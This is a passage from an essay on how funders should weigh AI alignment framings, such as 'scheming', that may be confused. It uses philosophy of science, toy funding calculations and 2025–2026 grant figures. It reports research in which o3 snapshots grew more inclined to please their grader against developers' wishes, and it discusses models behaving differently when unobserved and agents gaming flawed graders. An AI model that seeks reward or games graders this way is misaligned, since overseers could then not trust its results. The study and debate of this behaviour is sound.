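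Someone who ignores very small probabilities may reject the whole calculation. The doubtful project has a one in two million chance of saving humanity, and the better one has a one in 200,000 chance. Thorstad mentions that the mathematician Émile Borel recommended discounting probabilities of around one in a million, which would rule out only the doubtful project. The Marquis de Condorcet's limit of around one in 100,000 would rule out both, while the philosopher Bradley Monton's proposed limit is low enough to keep both. These limits are hard to apply to research, because a funder could combine a thousand small projects into one large programme whose total probability of success exceeds all three limits.

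### When the stakes no longer cancel

The result changes if no better framing exists, because the funder must then choose between the doubtful framing, a different cause and the search for a better question. Searching can be worth a lot. Suppose it would cost a tenth of the project's budget and have a 20% chance of producing the better-posed framing, and that the value of later work is proportional to the money left. If the search succeeds, the rest of the budget saves 36,900 lives in expectation. If it fails, the funder returns to the doubtful framing and saves 3,690. Searching first therefore saves about 10,300 lives on average, compared with 4,100 for starting on the doubtful framing immediately. With these figures, searching first is better if it has more than about a 1.2% chance of success.

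A defender may also say that the two framings describe different dangers. Suppose a framing of AI-written malware is perfectly clear, but the worst attack it covers would kill ten million people. If its other figures matched those of the better-posed framing, work on it would save 50 lives in expectation, compared with 4,100 for the doubtful framing, so in this case the stakes do favour the doubtful problem.

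The dispute then depends on how much the dangers covered by the old and new framings overlap. The test for reward-seeking, for instance, leaves out the older fear of a machine that seizes its own reward supply. If that fear is reasonable, the old framing still has a use. But the better-posed framing doesn't have to cover everything. In the example, it remains more valuable as long as it covers at least a tenth of the danger. A defender of the old framing who thinks the new one covers less should be able to describe a catastrophe that the new one would miss.

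Confused work may also do harm, and Chappell's exception applies to such cases. A developer might run a test for scheming that measures nothing important, take a good result as evidence of safety, and release a dangerous model it would otherwise have held back. The doubtful framing has a 95% chance of missing the danger and a 5% chance of capturing it, so it is nineteen times as likely to be wrong as right. If the work averts a catastrophe in one case out of 10,000 when the framing is right, the expected benefit is canceled if the work causes a catastrophe in just one case out of 190,000 when the framing is wrong. Counting future generations doesn't change this comparison, because the same lives are at stake either way.

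Thorstad's warning applies to critics, who can invent harmful consequences as easily as defenders can invent benefits. A critic who says that research on scheming makes people less safe needs to show how, for example by identifying developers who have relaxed their safeguards because of a meaningless test.

### Problems that may mean nothing

All these calculations include some chance that the framing captures the danger. A wholly meaningless framing has no such chance, because its claims are neither true nor false. A project devoted to it cannot succeed on its own terms, so multiplying its chance of success by 8.2 billion still gives zero.

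People are usually unsure whether a framing is meaningless. The 5% in the example therefore multiplies the chance that the framing refers to something definite by the chance that, if it does, the thing it refers to would cause the catastrophe. A reader might put the first at 20% and the second at 25%.

A defender might argue, by analogy with Chappell, that researchers can ignore the chance that "scheming" is meaningless and act as if it means something. Chappell argues that people making a decision can ignore the possibility that they are completely clueless about the far future, because it gives them no reason to choose one action over another. He compares this with moral nihilism, the view that nothing matters. If nihilism is true, no choice is better than any other, so we may as well act as if it is false.

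The analogy with nihilism fails because nihilism would make every project worthless, but if "scheming" means nothing, only work on scheming loses its value. Bed nets still save lives, and a clearer framing may still help prevent a catastrophe. The calculation therefore has to include the 95% chance that the framing misses the danger.

Some people will feel unable to give a single probability that a concept makes sense, and might say only that the framing has between a 0% and a 10% chance of capturing the danger. The doubtful project would then save between zero and 8,200 lives in expectation. Even 8,200 is well below the 41,000 for the better-posed framing, so a funder could choose between the two without a single probability. The range would not settle the comparison with bed nets.

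A person may also think that a framing is meaningless as it stands but that researchers could repair it, as they did with reward-seeking. The 5% is then mostly the chance that a repair succeeds. High stakes are therefore a reason to fund the repair before funding large experiments that assume it has succeeded.

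## How much effort a possibly confused problem deserves

A funder who agrees that a doubtful framing deserves some support still has to decide how much to give and what kind of work to fund. Philosophers of science have faced a similar question about new theories since the 1970s. New theories usually start with less evidence than the ones they might replace, and nobody would develop them if scientists worked only on what they already believed.

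### What makes an idea worth working on

Larry Laudan, who distinguished acceptance from pursuit, proposed a rule for each. Scientists should accept the research tradition that solves the most problems, and pursue the one currently adding solutions fastest. The second rule gives a young tradition with few successes a chance against an old one with many. Nyrup (2017), in *Hypothesis Generation and Pursuit in Scientific Reasoning*, objects that Laudan looks only at past performance, when the decision to pursue a tradition depends on what further work will achieve.

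Duerr and Fischer (2025) point out in *Rationally warranted promise* that general relativity flourished for about a decade after 1915, stagnated from 1925 to 1955 and then revived. By Laudan's rule, it was not worth pursuing during those thirty years. But a theory can also progress slowly because few people are working on it. Likewise, slow progress on a doubtful alignment problem may be a sign of confusion or only of neglect. Apparently fast progress can mislead too, because researchers can publish steadily on a confused problem without anyone knowing whether they have solved anything.

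Later accounts weigh costs against benefits. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote of an "economy of research", since testing any hypothesis takes time, energy and money. Nyrup turns this idea into decision theory. A scientist who starts out undecided about a hypothesis may end up accepting it, rejecting it or still undecided. She gains if she accepts a truth or rejects a falsehood, loses if she makes either mistake, and gains nothing if she remains undecided. In its simplest form, with equal gains and equal losses, the expected gain is:

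P(true) × [P(accept if true) × gain − P(reject if true) × loss] + P(false) × [P(reject if false) × gain − P(accept if false) × loss]

The formula shows why an unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing, and why confusion is a different problem from improbability. Suppose a study of whether models scheme has a 70% chance of reaching the right verdict and a 10% chance of reaching the wrong one, whether or not they do. A right verdict is worth 10 units and a wrong one is worth −10. The study is worth 6 units, whether the chance that models scheme is 5% or 50%. But the formula applies only to claims that are true or false. If there is an even chance that "models scheme" is neither, and we would learn nothing from the study in that case, the study's value falls to 3 units.

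Duerr and Fischer measure the benefits by the qualities a theory is likely to have if the work goes well, such as explanatory power, coherence and the capacity to suggest new ideas. The work mainly takes researchers' time and effort. Some experiments are especially worthwhile because any result would be informative. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for example, expected to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. Likewise, developers would have learned something from the test for reward-seeking whether or not the two copies of o3 behaved differently. A defender who can describe such an experiment has largely answered the charge of confusion.

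Most reasons for pursuing a theory are not evidence that it is true. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, gives testability as an example. Most testable theories are false, but a test will teach researchers something either way. An anomaly, or a fact the theory has trouble explaining, counts against the theory but also gives researchers something to work on. Neglect can be a reason too, because one more person can contribute more where few others are working, even though other scientists' lack of interest suggests that the theory is wrong. Fleisher supposes that the bacterial theory of ulcers deserved a probability of about 15% when almost nobody was studying it.

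Fleisher nevertheless considers these reasons epistemic and not merely practical, because they concern the success of inquiry and apply to people regardless of what they want. He imagines an archaeologist, Archer, who could investigate whether a style of pottery came from the Maya or from the Inuit. Researching the Mayan hypothesis would mean working in pleasant weather, and researching the Inuit one would mean working in unpleasant weather. Many researchers are already pursuing the Mayan hypothesis, and almost nobody is pursuing the other. Even though Archer cares only about the weather, we can still fault him as an inquirer if he chooses the Mayan hypothesis too.

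A new test for scheming would be a reason to study scheming, even for someone unmoved by the stakes, but not a reason for the official to raise her estimate of 5%. A critic may rightly say that the existence of a test doesn't show that models scheme, but this doesn't answer the case for running it.

### The dispute over string theory

Cabrera argues in *String Theory, Non-Empirical Theory Assessment, and the Context of Pursuit* that physicists and philosophers in the long dispute over string theory have confused believing the theory with pursuing it. String theory describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, and its supporters hope it will unite gravity with the other three fundamental forces. A direct test would need far more energy than any existing accelerator can supply. The theory also has about 10^500 possible solutions, and nobody knows which one describes our universe.

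Both sides accept these facts. The physicist Lee Smolin blames string theory's popularity on groupthink and compares the theory to intelligent design. The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks string theorists have begun to assess theories in a new way that relies less on experiment. One of his arguments is that physicists have no other theory that unites all four forces.

Cabrera's explanation is simpler. Critics point out that nobody has shown string theory to be true, defenders reply that it is too promising to abandon, and both use terms such as "trust" and "believe in" that hide the difference between believing a theory and working on it. Another critic, Peter Woit, complains that prominent theorists choose to believe string theory must be true instead of giving it up for its lack of predictions. He overlooks that someone can work on it without believing it. Smolin concedes that string theory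 deserves study, and mainly objects that it gets too much attention. The lack of an alternative is a weak reason to believe a theory but a much better reason to keep working on it.

The explanation does not fit everyone. Cabrera acknowledges that Dawid, at a conference in Munich, explicitly called his arguments reasons to believe, so some of the disagreement is real.

People who argue about AI often talk past each other because one side is discussing whether to believe a claim and the other whether to investigate it. When Thorstad says that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking fail, and a defender replies that the danger is too serious to ignore, both may be right. But the charge of confusion is harder to deal with, because a critic who says that "scheming" refers to nothing definite is objecting to investigating the idea as well as to believing it.

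Cabrera's analysis gives the defender a partial reply. Scientists can work on an idea that is still too vague to believe, or even one that contradicts itself, perhaps to remove the contradiction. Like high stakes, this is a reason to try to repair the concept of "scheming" before running large experiments on it.

### Dividing a field between two framings

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, doubts that distinguishing belief from pursuit is enough to justify work on an unlikely theory. A lone scientist who wanted the truth would pursue the theory she thought most likely. Choosing another makes sense only when colleagues are already working on the most likely one.

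He tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a "very important molecule". Each has a better chance of finding it with X-ray photographs than by guessing and building models, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building would have worked, so they have not found the structure.

To find the best division, Kitcher considers cases where each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Suppose a field of 100 people has two rival framings of a danger, and at most one of them is right. The stronger framing has a 60% chance of being right and the weaker one has 10%, which leaves a 30% chance that both are wrong. If a framing is right, n researchers solve the problem with probability 1 − exp(−n/20), where exp is the exponential function. Twenty researchers would then have a 63% chance, and sixty would have 95%. If n people work on the stronger framing, the field's chance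 of success is:

0.6 × [1 − exp(−n/20)] + 0.1 × [1 − exp(−(100 − n)/20)]

The easiest way to find the best division is to add people one at a time. The first person is six times as useful on the stronger framing, but each later person adds less there. The 36th person on it raises the chance of success by 0.51 percentage points. The 37th would add 0.48 points on the stronger framing, or 0.49 as the first person on the weaker one. A field of 36 or fewer should therefore put everyone on the stronger framing, and a larger field should split everyone after the 36th about equally between the two. A field of 100 would put 68 people on the stronger framing and 32 on the weaker.

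| On the stronger framing | On the weaker framing | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 59.6% |
| 68 | 32 | 66.0% |
| 50 | 50 | 64.3% |
| 0 | 100 | 9.9% |

Researchers may not divide themselves this way. Kitcher suggests that ambition can help, because a scientist who wants a prize may prefer a less crowded approach. Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that rewarding only the first person to make a discovery, as science does, is a good way to allocate effort among research programmes.

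In this example, however, ambition alone would not draw researchers to the weaker framing. If all 100 people work on the stronger framing and have equal chances of winning a prize, each person's chance is 0.596%. Someone who moved alone to the weaker framing would have only a 0.488% chance. Nobody would gain by moving until the field had 123 people, so a funder who wanted 32 researchers on the weaker framing would have to pay for those posts specifically.

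Other philosophers doubt that these models support general conclusions about rewards. Michael Weisberg reports on his project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, that when he and Ryan Muldoon slightly weakened two key assumptions, the models behaved quite differently. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that rewarding only the first discoverer discourages scientists from repeating each other's work. This is a particular worry in alignment research, where Navaie found a lack of independent checks.

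### Where confusion enters the calculation

The division into 68 and 32 depends on several assumptions:

- At most one framing is right, and everyone agrees on the 60% and the 10%.
- Researchers are equally able and can change framings at no cost. Viola (2015), in *Some remark on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that moving a scientist from one method to another always costs something.
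- The first few researchers achieve the most. Kitcher also considers problems that need a critical mass. If a framing needed 60 people to reach its full potential, a team of five would achieve about 2% of it, compared with 22% in the example above.
- Each framing has some chance of leading to a solution, and people will recognise a solution when they find it.

The last assumption may not hold if the weaker framing is confused, because the 32 people working on it would then contribute nothing, and adding another thousand would not help.

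Doubt about whether a framing is confused has a more gradual effect. Suppose the field's 10% estimate for the weaker framing assumed that the framing made sense, and a critic then persuades everyone that there is an 80% chance it does not. The estimate falls to 2%. If the stronger framing stays at 60%, the best division is now 84 and 16, so a strong but inconclusive case for confusion halves the weaker framing's team. The last person should leave only when the weaker framing's chance falls below about 0.4%.

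The calculation does not show how large the whole field should be. If critics lowered both estimates by a factor of ten, to 6% and 1%, the best division would still be 68 and 32, but the chance of success would fall to 6.6%. Some of those researchers might then do more good in other fields. Kitcher notes that society has to divide its scientists between fields as well as within them.

### Work inside a framing and work on it

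People who work inside a framing take its concepts for granted. For example, they might train a model to scheme less and report that the rate of scheming has fallen. Others work on the framing by examining its concepts. They might define "scheming", derive a test that would distinguish it from obedience, or design the control conditions that Summerfield and colleagues found missing.

Work that examines a framing is much less vulnerable to a charge of confusion than work that relies on it, because it does not assume that the charge is false. If researchers find a workable test, they have answered the critic. If they show that no test is possible, they have given funders a good reason to retire the framing. Work that relies on the framing can lose its main result, since a lower rate of scheming tells us nothing if the term "scheming" is meaningless. Its raw observations may still be useful,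 because a record of what a model did, and under which instructions, remains accurate however researchers later describe the behaviour.

The example can show how much it might be worth to settle first whether the weaker framing is confused. Suppose the weaker framing has a 20% chance of making sense and, if it does, a 50% chance of being right, which gives the original 10%. The stronger framing has a 40% chance of being right if the weaker one makes sense and 65% if it does not, which averages 60%. A field that knew whether the weaker framing made sense would put 52 people on it if it did and nobody on it if it did not. The field's overall chance of success would rise from 66.0% to 68.2%. It could use up to a quarter of its researchers to get a reliable answer and still do no worse than before.

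Researchers may not get a reliable answer, and conceptual work can drag on as long as any other kind. Ngo's question about what it would mean to solve metaphilosophy applies here too. The best protection is to aim for something other people can use, such as a test. This often requires experiments as well as definitions, as it did for reward-seeking.

### Between keeping and retiring

A funder has at least four alternatives to supporting a framing as it stands or dropping it, and the alternatives suit different kinds of confusion.

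The easiest response is to give the problem a more neutral name. Some critics of the word "reward", for example, would rather call the score used in training a "reinforcement signal". A new name helps when people have been drawing conclusions from the old one, but not when the concept itself is empty.

If a framing conflates different things, researchers can separate them, as Thorstad did with instrumental convergence. For scheming, they could ask separately whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching, and whether it does so to protect a goal of its own. They can study the first two questions without settling what a goal is. If Belrose and Pope are right about goals, researchers need to drop only the third.

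A funder can also shift the burden of proof by setting an end date. When funding is open-ended, a critic has to argue for stopping it, but when a grant expires after two years, the defender has to argue for renewing it. Recent output can mislead as a condition for renewal, since someone who judged general relativity that way in 1940 would have given up on it too soon. For a framing that may be confused, it would be better to ask for a test that could count against it, which a small team might produce even in a neglected area.

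Finally, a funder can retire a framing and say in advance what would revive it. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, most notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks science was better off for it. If a funder had retired the theory then, it could easily have stated a condition for revival, such as the discovery of a large enough force.

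A condition for resuming work is harder to state when the framing is confused, because a condition that uses the disputed term will be as unclear as the framing. For example, "resume if a model schemes" would only restart the argument about what counts as scheming. "Resume if a model copies itself to another computer without being instructed to" would be much easier to apply, though somebody would have to keep enough expertise to notice it.

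The critics who in 2024 called the field's ideas confused recommended something similar. They wanted researchers to keep testing for scheming, and they wanted decisive, specific countermeasures if anyone observed an AI seeking power on its own.

### Whether weak programmes would ever end

One objection is that all these options help weak programmes to survive. Researchers can rename a framing so that its critics have to start again, or split it into three and apply for a grant for each. Funders can postpone an end date, and a loosely worded condition for revival will eventually seem to be met. Cabrera quotes the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought a scientist could rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtook it, "and even after", but by that standard no programme would ever have to stop.

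Funders can prevent some of this by requiring researchers who rename or divide a framing to answer the objections to the original. They can also have someone outside the programme judge whether it has met its conditions. But some weak work will probably survive, and how much that matters depends on the size of the field.

Suppose everyone in a field works on the stronger framing, and ten people move to one that turns out to be completely confused. The field's chance of success falls by only about 0.3 percentage points if it has 100 people, but by 6.4 points if it has 36. If the second framing had a 2% chance of being right, ten people working on it would add about 0.8 points in either case, which more than makes up for the loss in the larger field but not in the smaller one. The objection is therefore serious for research on scheming, if that field is still as small as Summerfield and colleagues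 suggest. A small field should set a doubtful framing aside until someone proposes a usable test, while a large one can keep a few people working on it.

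## The cost in money, working time and expertise

The smaller the field of AI safety is, the more damage a confused framing does to it. In September 2025, organisations devoted to AI safety employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 worked in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar work. These figures are based on a list of organisations and guesses at how many people each employs. The list gives ten people for one research centre, but a member of its staff put the number at about 18. The list also leaves out academics who study AI safety outside these organisations, and it counts some people who spend only part of their time on the subject.

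Spending has grown faster than the workforce. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares Coefficient with other grant-makers and gives it a higher figure for 2025 because it uses a broader category.

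| Grant-maker | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |
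| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The totals are approximate because many entries are guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gave it to another. The table also leaves out what AI developers spend on their own safety teams.

None of these sources divides spending by framing, so the share that goes to scheming or instrumental convergence is unknown. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants only by broad cause, such as AI or biosecurity. A few individual grants are easy to identify. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants worth just over $5 million in total, including one to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming. By November 2026, a small fund for research on corrigibility, or whether AI systems accept correction, had awarded about $207,000 that year.

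*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of research directions in the field, offers the closest thing to a trend. Work on foundations and strategy made up 67% of the events it records for 2005–2013 and 6% of those for 2024–2026. But these figures count events rather than spending, and the category includes plenty of work that nobody calls confused. Even complete grant records might not settle the question, because a funder would probably file research on the internal workings of models under interpretability, while critics suspect that much of it exists largely to catch deceptive AI.

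### When one funder decides

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the expected 2026 total. Its share is falling, but funding is less varied than the table makes it look, because most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026. Coefficient has been looking for other donors, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from them that year across all its causes.

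In early 2025, many AI safety organisations received about 80% of their budget from Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation. If a group of ten people loses 80% of its budget, it can pay two of them. The funder can withdraw the money without calling the group's framing confused or giving any other reason. If nobody else will pay for the work, the framing is dropped in practice.

Researchers defending a problem that has been called confused may not get the chance to make their case to a funder. In Manifund's table, the funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8% of the total. The largest funders mostly look for projects themselves, although Coefficient also invites proposals on subjects it has chosen. Coefficient says staff time is the main limit on its work and expects to keep turning down good proposals. A typical grant there needs the approval of only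 one person besides the grant-maker who investigated it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grant-maker on Coefficient's AI teams would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If that grant-maker finds "scheming" hopelessly vague, their opinion may affect funding for work on it more than any published argument does.

The number of funders also affects who has to persuade whom. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of wrongly judging a sound framing confused. With a single funder, the framing loses its funding 30% of the time, but five funders judging independently all reject it only about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose each funder has a 30% chance of failing to notice that a framing is confused. A single funder supports the confused framing 30% of the time, but at least one of the five does so 83% of the time.

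When a field has one funder, the burden of proof falls on whoever defends the problem, because they have to convince that funder. With five funders, the burden shifts to the critic, who has to convince them all. Nobody chose the number of funders for that reason. Funders who take the same advice and read the same essays will behave more like one funder than five.

### Hours lost to a bad framing

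One critic who called the field's ideas confused in 2024 estimated that the field's early mistakes had wasted tens of thousands of researcher-hours. These included thousands of the critic's own hours, spent on theorems about power-seeking because of the belief that AI would try to maximise its reward.

At 2,000 hours a year, 20,000 hours is ten years of one person's work and 90,000 hours is 45 years. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year, the loss is between $2.5 million and about $11 million, which is less than 1% of what grant-makers expect to give in 2026. But the field was much smaller when people made these mistakes. In a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel estimated that fewer than a hundred people were working on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. A field of that size would need nearly half a year to do 45 years of one person's work.

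The critic did not explain the estimate, which could be too high or too low. The hours were not entirely wasted, because the theorems are still true and Thorstad used them to show exactly where one argument for danger fails. But people who never believed the original ideas may have inherited problems from them. The critic's example is safety methods in which AI systems debate each other, which seem to be based on the assumption that a model is motivated by its training signal. Nobody has counted the hours spent on such work.

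Garfinkel shared the worry about weak foundations but drew a different conclusion about funding. In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he said that he disagreed with much of the most carefully developed arguments that AI is dangerous, and that the newer arguments he found more plausible existed mainly as a few blog posts. He would not be comfortable urging people to put millions of dollars into the field or change their careers if those posts were the only basis for doing so. His estimate of the chance of an existential AI accident had fallen roughly tenfold.

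He still wanted the field to grow. He compared the classic arguments to a mathematical proof with gaps, where it makes sense to see whether someone can fill them before assuming that the theorem is false. He also knew of no other cause that offered a sure way to improve the long-term future, and hardly anyone was working on this one. In a remark added after the interview, he noted that making and marketing *The Boss Baby*, a 2017 animated film, had cost more than anyone had ever spent on long-term AI safety and governance research. He thought the field deserved at least five times the film's cost.

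If the film cost $250 million to make and market, Garfinkel's minimum was $1.25 billion, and grant-makers expect to give more than that in 2026 alone. The argument that the field should grow because it is neglected is therefore weaker than in 2020, while his complaint about scrutiny now applies to far more money. Scrutiny also takes little time. Garfinkel thought that someone with five free hours a week could improve on the existing write-ups of the newer arguments. Over a year, that is about 250 hours, a tiny fraction of the time the critic believed the field had lost.

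### A claim that critics called nonsense

The same critic's main example of a confused idea was the claim that reinforcement learning produces AI that seeks reward. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the method typically involves creating a system that tries to maximise a reward signal. He thought such a system would tend to take control of the signal as it became more intelligent, so he considered reinforcement learning unpromising. The critic called this nonsense, arguing that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train a system that deliberately sought reward, and that the method had become one of the best tools for making models behave well.

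Two years later, Højmark and colleagues published their test, after an earlier version had failed. In that version, they had trained models on invented documents about one party's taste in code, and the models' code changed by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. The models were generalising one party's preferences to everyone. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too.

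The researchers therefore gave the parties conflicting preferences, as in the test with the broken promise. There were four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law that served as a control. The preferences concerned three choices of style with no right answer. For instance, the grader might prefer double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership single ones, or the reverse. The researchers trained 36 copies of each of four o3 snapshots and tested them on 14 coding tasks.

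On average across these tasks, later snapshots sided more with the grader, whichever party opposed it. Their preferences among the other three parties changed much less, which suggests that they had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The difference between early and late snapshots in their tendency to break a promise also appeared in a second honesty test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

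To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three other models, each to please a known party, and found that the test could mostly identify that party. But on three tasks out of four, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. They attribute this to weak training of that model. A bias in the test towards the grader could also explain it, although a constant bias would not explain why the effect grew during o3's training. That growth was uneven, with mixed results on two of the four main coding tasks.

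These results support part of the older claim. Reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes its grader wants, even against its developers' wishes. Such a system has now been trained, at least in the broad sense the researchers use. In their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they expect reward-seeking to grow as developers do more of this kind of training.

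The results do not show that reinforcement learning must have this effect, or that a more intelligent model would take control of its own reward signal. The snapshots had received no safety training, and nearly all the tasks involved writing code. The critic was also right that reward does not have to become a model's goal. Højmark and colleagues agree that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. Bostrom's conclusion that reinforcement learning looked unpromising has held up poorly, since every leading developer uses it.

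If researchers had dropped the question in 2024, they would probably have returned to it soon. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, o3 snapshots mentioned their graders in about 30% of transcripts, and models from other developers have also begun to reason about how someone might score their work. The main harm would have been the delay, during which a developer might have trusted a model's good results on honesty tests without knowing that they depended on the model's prediction of what the grader would reward.

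In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in a problem stays constant while its reasons keep changing. A new definition of reward-seeking replaced a discredited one, which a critic could call justification drift, but the new definition came with a test the model could have passed. Researchers are still revising the idea. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, argues that people defined the category too carelessly and that several neighbouring motives are at least as plausible as a desire for reward.

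### A programme that ended for lack of time

A research programme can also lose its people without anyone deciding that its ideas are confused. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, was one of the first organisations to work on AI alignment. Its Agent Foundations team studied the theory of idealised agents, including what it means for an agent to have goals and make decisions. Critics find these concepts, among others, muddled, so the team was doing some of the clarifying they ask for.

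In its strategy update of January 2024, MIRI called it very unlikely that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In June, it announced that it was parting ways with the team. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set the team up, increasingly doubted that this kind of work would produce significant results in time, because AI was progressing so fast. MIRI's leaders praised some of the team's work as stellar. They considered giving the team a new focus, or making it an independent group with restricted funding under MIRI's sponsorship, but decided against both. By the end of the year, MIRI had turned to informing policymakers and the public, in the hope that governments would suspend frontier AI research.

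Lack of money does not seem to have forced the decision. MIRI expected to finish 2024 with $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years.

The team's members, including Scott Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. One of them wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* about being out of work for more than a month, without a grant yet. MIRI's deliberations, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of the researcher's time for research in the first half of the year. The researcher had also opened a Patreon account so readers could pay for the work directly. The 2025 list of organisations shows about eight people working on agent foundations in three small groups, compared with ten at MIRI before the closure, though it may miss people working alone.

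MIRI ended the programme because it expected the work to take more time than was left. If the problem is sound, a pause in AI development would make it worth working on again, whereas more time would not help with a confused problem. MIRI is campaigning for such a pause, and if governments agree to one, somebody will need the skills that the team had.

### Keeping a team in reserve

Those skills are hard to store because some of what researchers know is tacit, meaning they can use it but cannot fully write it down. For example, they know which promising-looking approaches always fail and when a surprising result is probably a bug. Højmark and colleagues found that their models could recite the planted facts but ignored them while writing code. They made the facts more prominent by dropping a tag from the training documents and leaving ordinary text out of the mix. They published this fix,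 but many others never reach a paper. Arguments get lost in the same way. Garfinkel found that people who worried about AI often had reasons that existed only in their heads or in private documents.

A funder who retires a framing could therefore pay a few people to keep its skills alive. Suppose a reserve team of six costs $1.5 million a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that the field will need it. If the field needs the team and it is there, it prevents a delay that would cost D. The team pays for itself if:

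0.05 × D > $1.5 million, so D > $30 million

The funder would wait 20 years on average before needing the team, and would spend $30 million on it in that time, though the team may never do anything useful. At the spending expected for 2026, a delay that wasted a fifth of the field's money for one month would cost about $31 million, not counting any harm from the danger itself.

The answer depends heavily on the 5%. If that is the yearly chance of needing the team when the framing makes sense, and a critic then shows an 80% chance that it doesn't, the overall chance falls to 1% a year, and the delay would have to cost more than $150 million to justify keeping the team. A good argument that the problem is confused therefore also weakens the case for keeping a reserve.

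A smaller reserve may be enough. One person costs $250,000 a year and might prevent a quarter of the delay by keeping good records and training newcomers. With the original 5%, keeping one person is the best choice if the delay would cost between $20 million and about $33 million. Below that range the funder should keep nobody, and above it the whole team. All of this assumes that people in reserve stay sharp, which they probably won't unless they have real work to do, such as looking for a test that could settle whether the framing is confused.

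### When research labour is cheap

AI agents now do a growing share of research, which might seem to make these costs trivial. If an agent can do in an afternoon what once took a researcher a month, a field could keep working on every doubtful framing, or drop them all and rebuild the ones it later needed.

But somebody still has to check the results. If agents speed up the research but not the checking, unchecked results pile up, and the experts who can check them become the bottleneck.

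Suppose an AI safety project once required $100,000 of research and $20,000 of expert checking, so that $1.2 million paid for ten projects. Agents then cut the price of the research to $5,000, and the same budget would pay for 48 projects, including checking. But if there are only enough experts to check ten projects a year, the field still gets ten reliable results a year, and the other reports go unchecked. If three of the ten checked projects belong to a confused framing, the field gets only seven useful results, and cheaper research can't replace the other three. Keeping a bad framing then mainly wastes experts' time. Projects under a confused framing may also take longer to check, because nobody can say what a correct answer would look like.

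Agents make retiring a good framing less costly in some respects. They can read a whole archive, rebuild lost software and repeat old experiments, so a field could restart an abandoned line of work more quickly. Suppose this reduces the cost of the delay from $30 million to $10 million. The team of six would no longer save more than it costs. But if one person working with agents could do the work of all six, a reserve costing $250,000 a year would be worthwhile whenever the delay would cost more than $5 million. That person should be someone who can tell a good result from a bad one, since the other skills are easier to replace.

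Agents could also help decide whether a framing is confused, by proposing definitions of "scheming" and searching for counterexamples. An expert can check a counterexample fairly quickly, so this is a good use of cheap labour. It is riskier to ask agents to solve the problem while its meaning is still in doubt. Højmark and colleagues warn that, when a grader is flawed, a reward-seeking model will optimise for what looks correct over what is correct. If nobody can say what would count as preventing deceptive alignment, every grader of that work is flawed, and reward-seeking agents will learn to write whatever the graders tend to accept.

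## The cost in public attention, credibility and recruitment

If the framing of an alignment problem is confused, people who already work on AI safety lose time and money. The framing also reaches newspaper readers, politicians who have to decide whether to trust the research, and students choosing a career, and it may go on misleading them for years after specialists have stopped using it.

### The charge of distraction

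Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and invasions of privacy. The 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price criticised made this charge. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) identifies two complaints in the editorial, that doomsday stories encourage countries to race each other in developing AI and that they let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. A sound framing could distract people as much as a confused one, but the attention a sound framing draws may at least help prevent a catastrophe.

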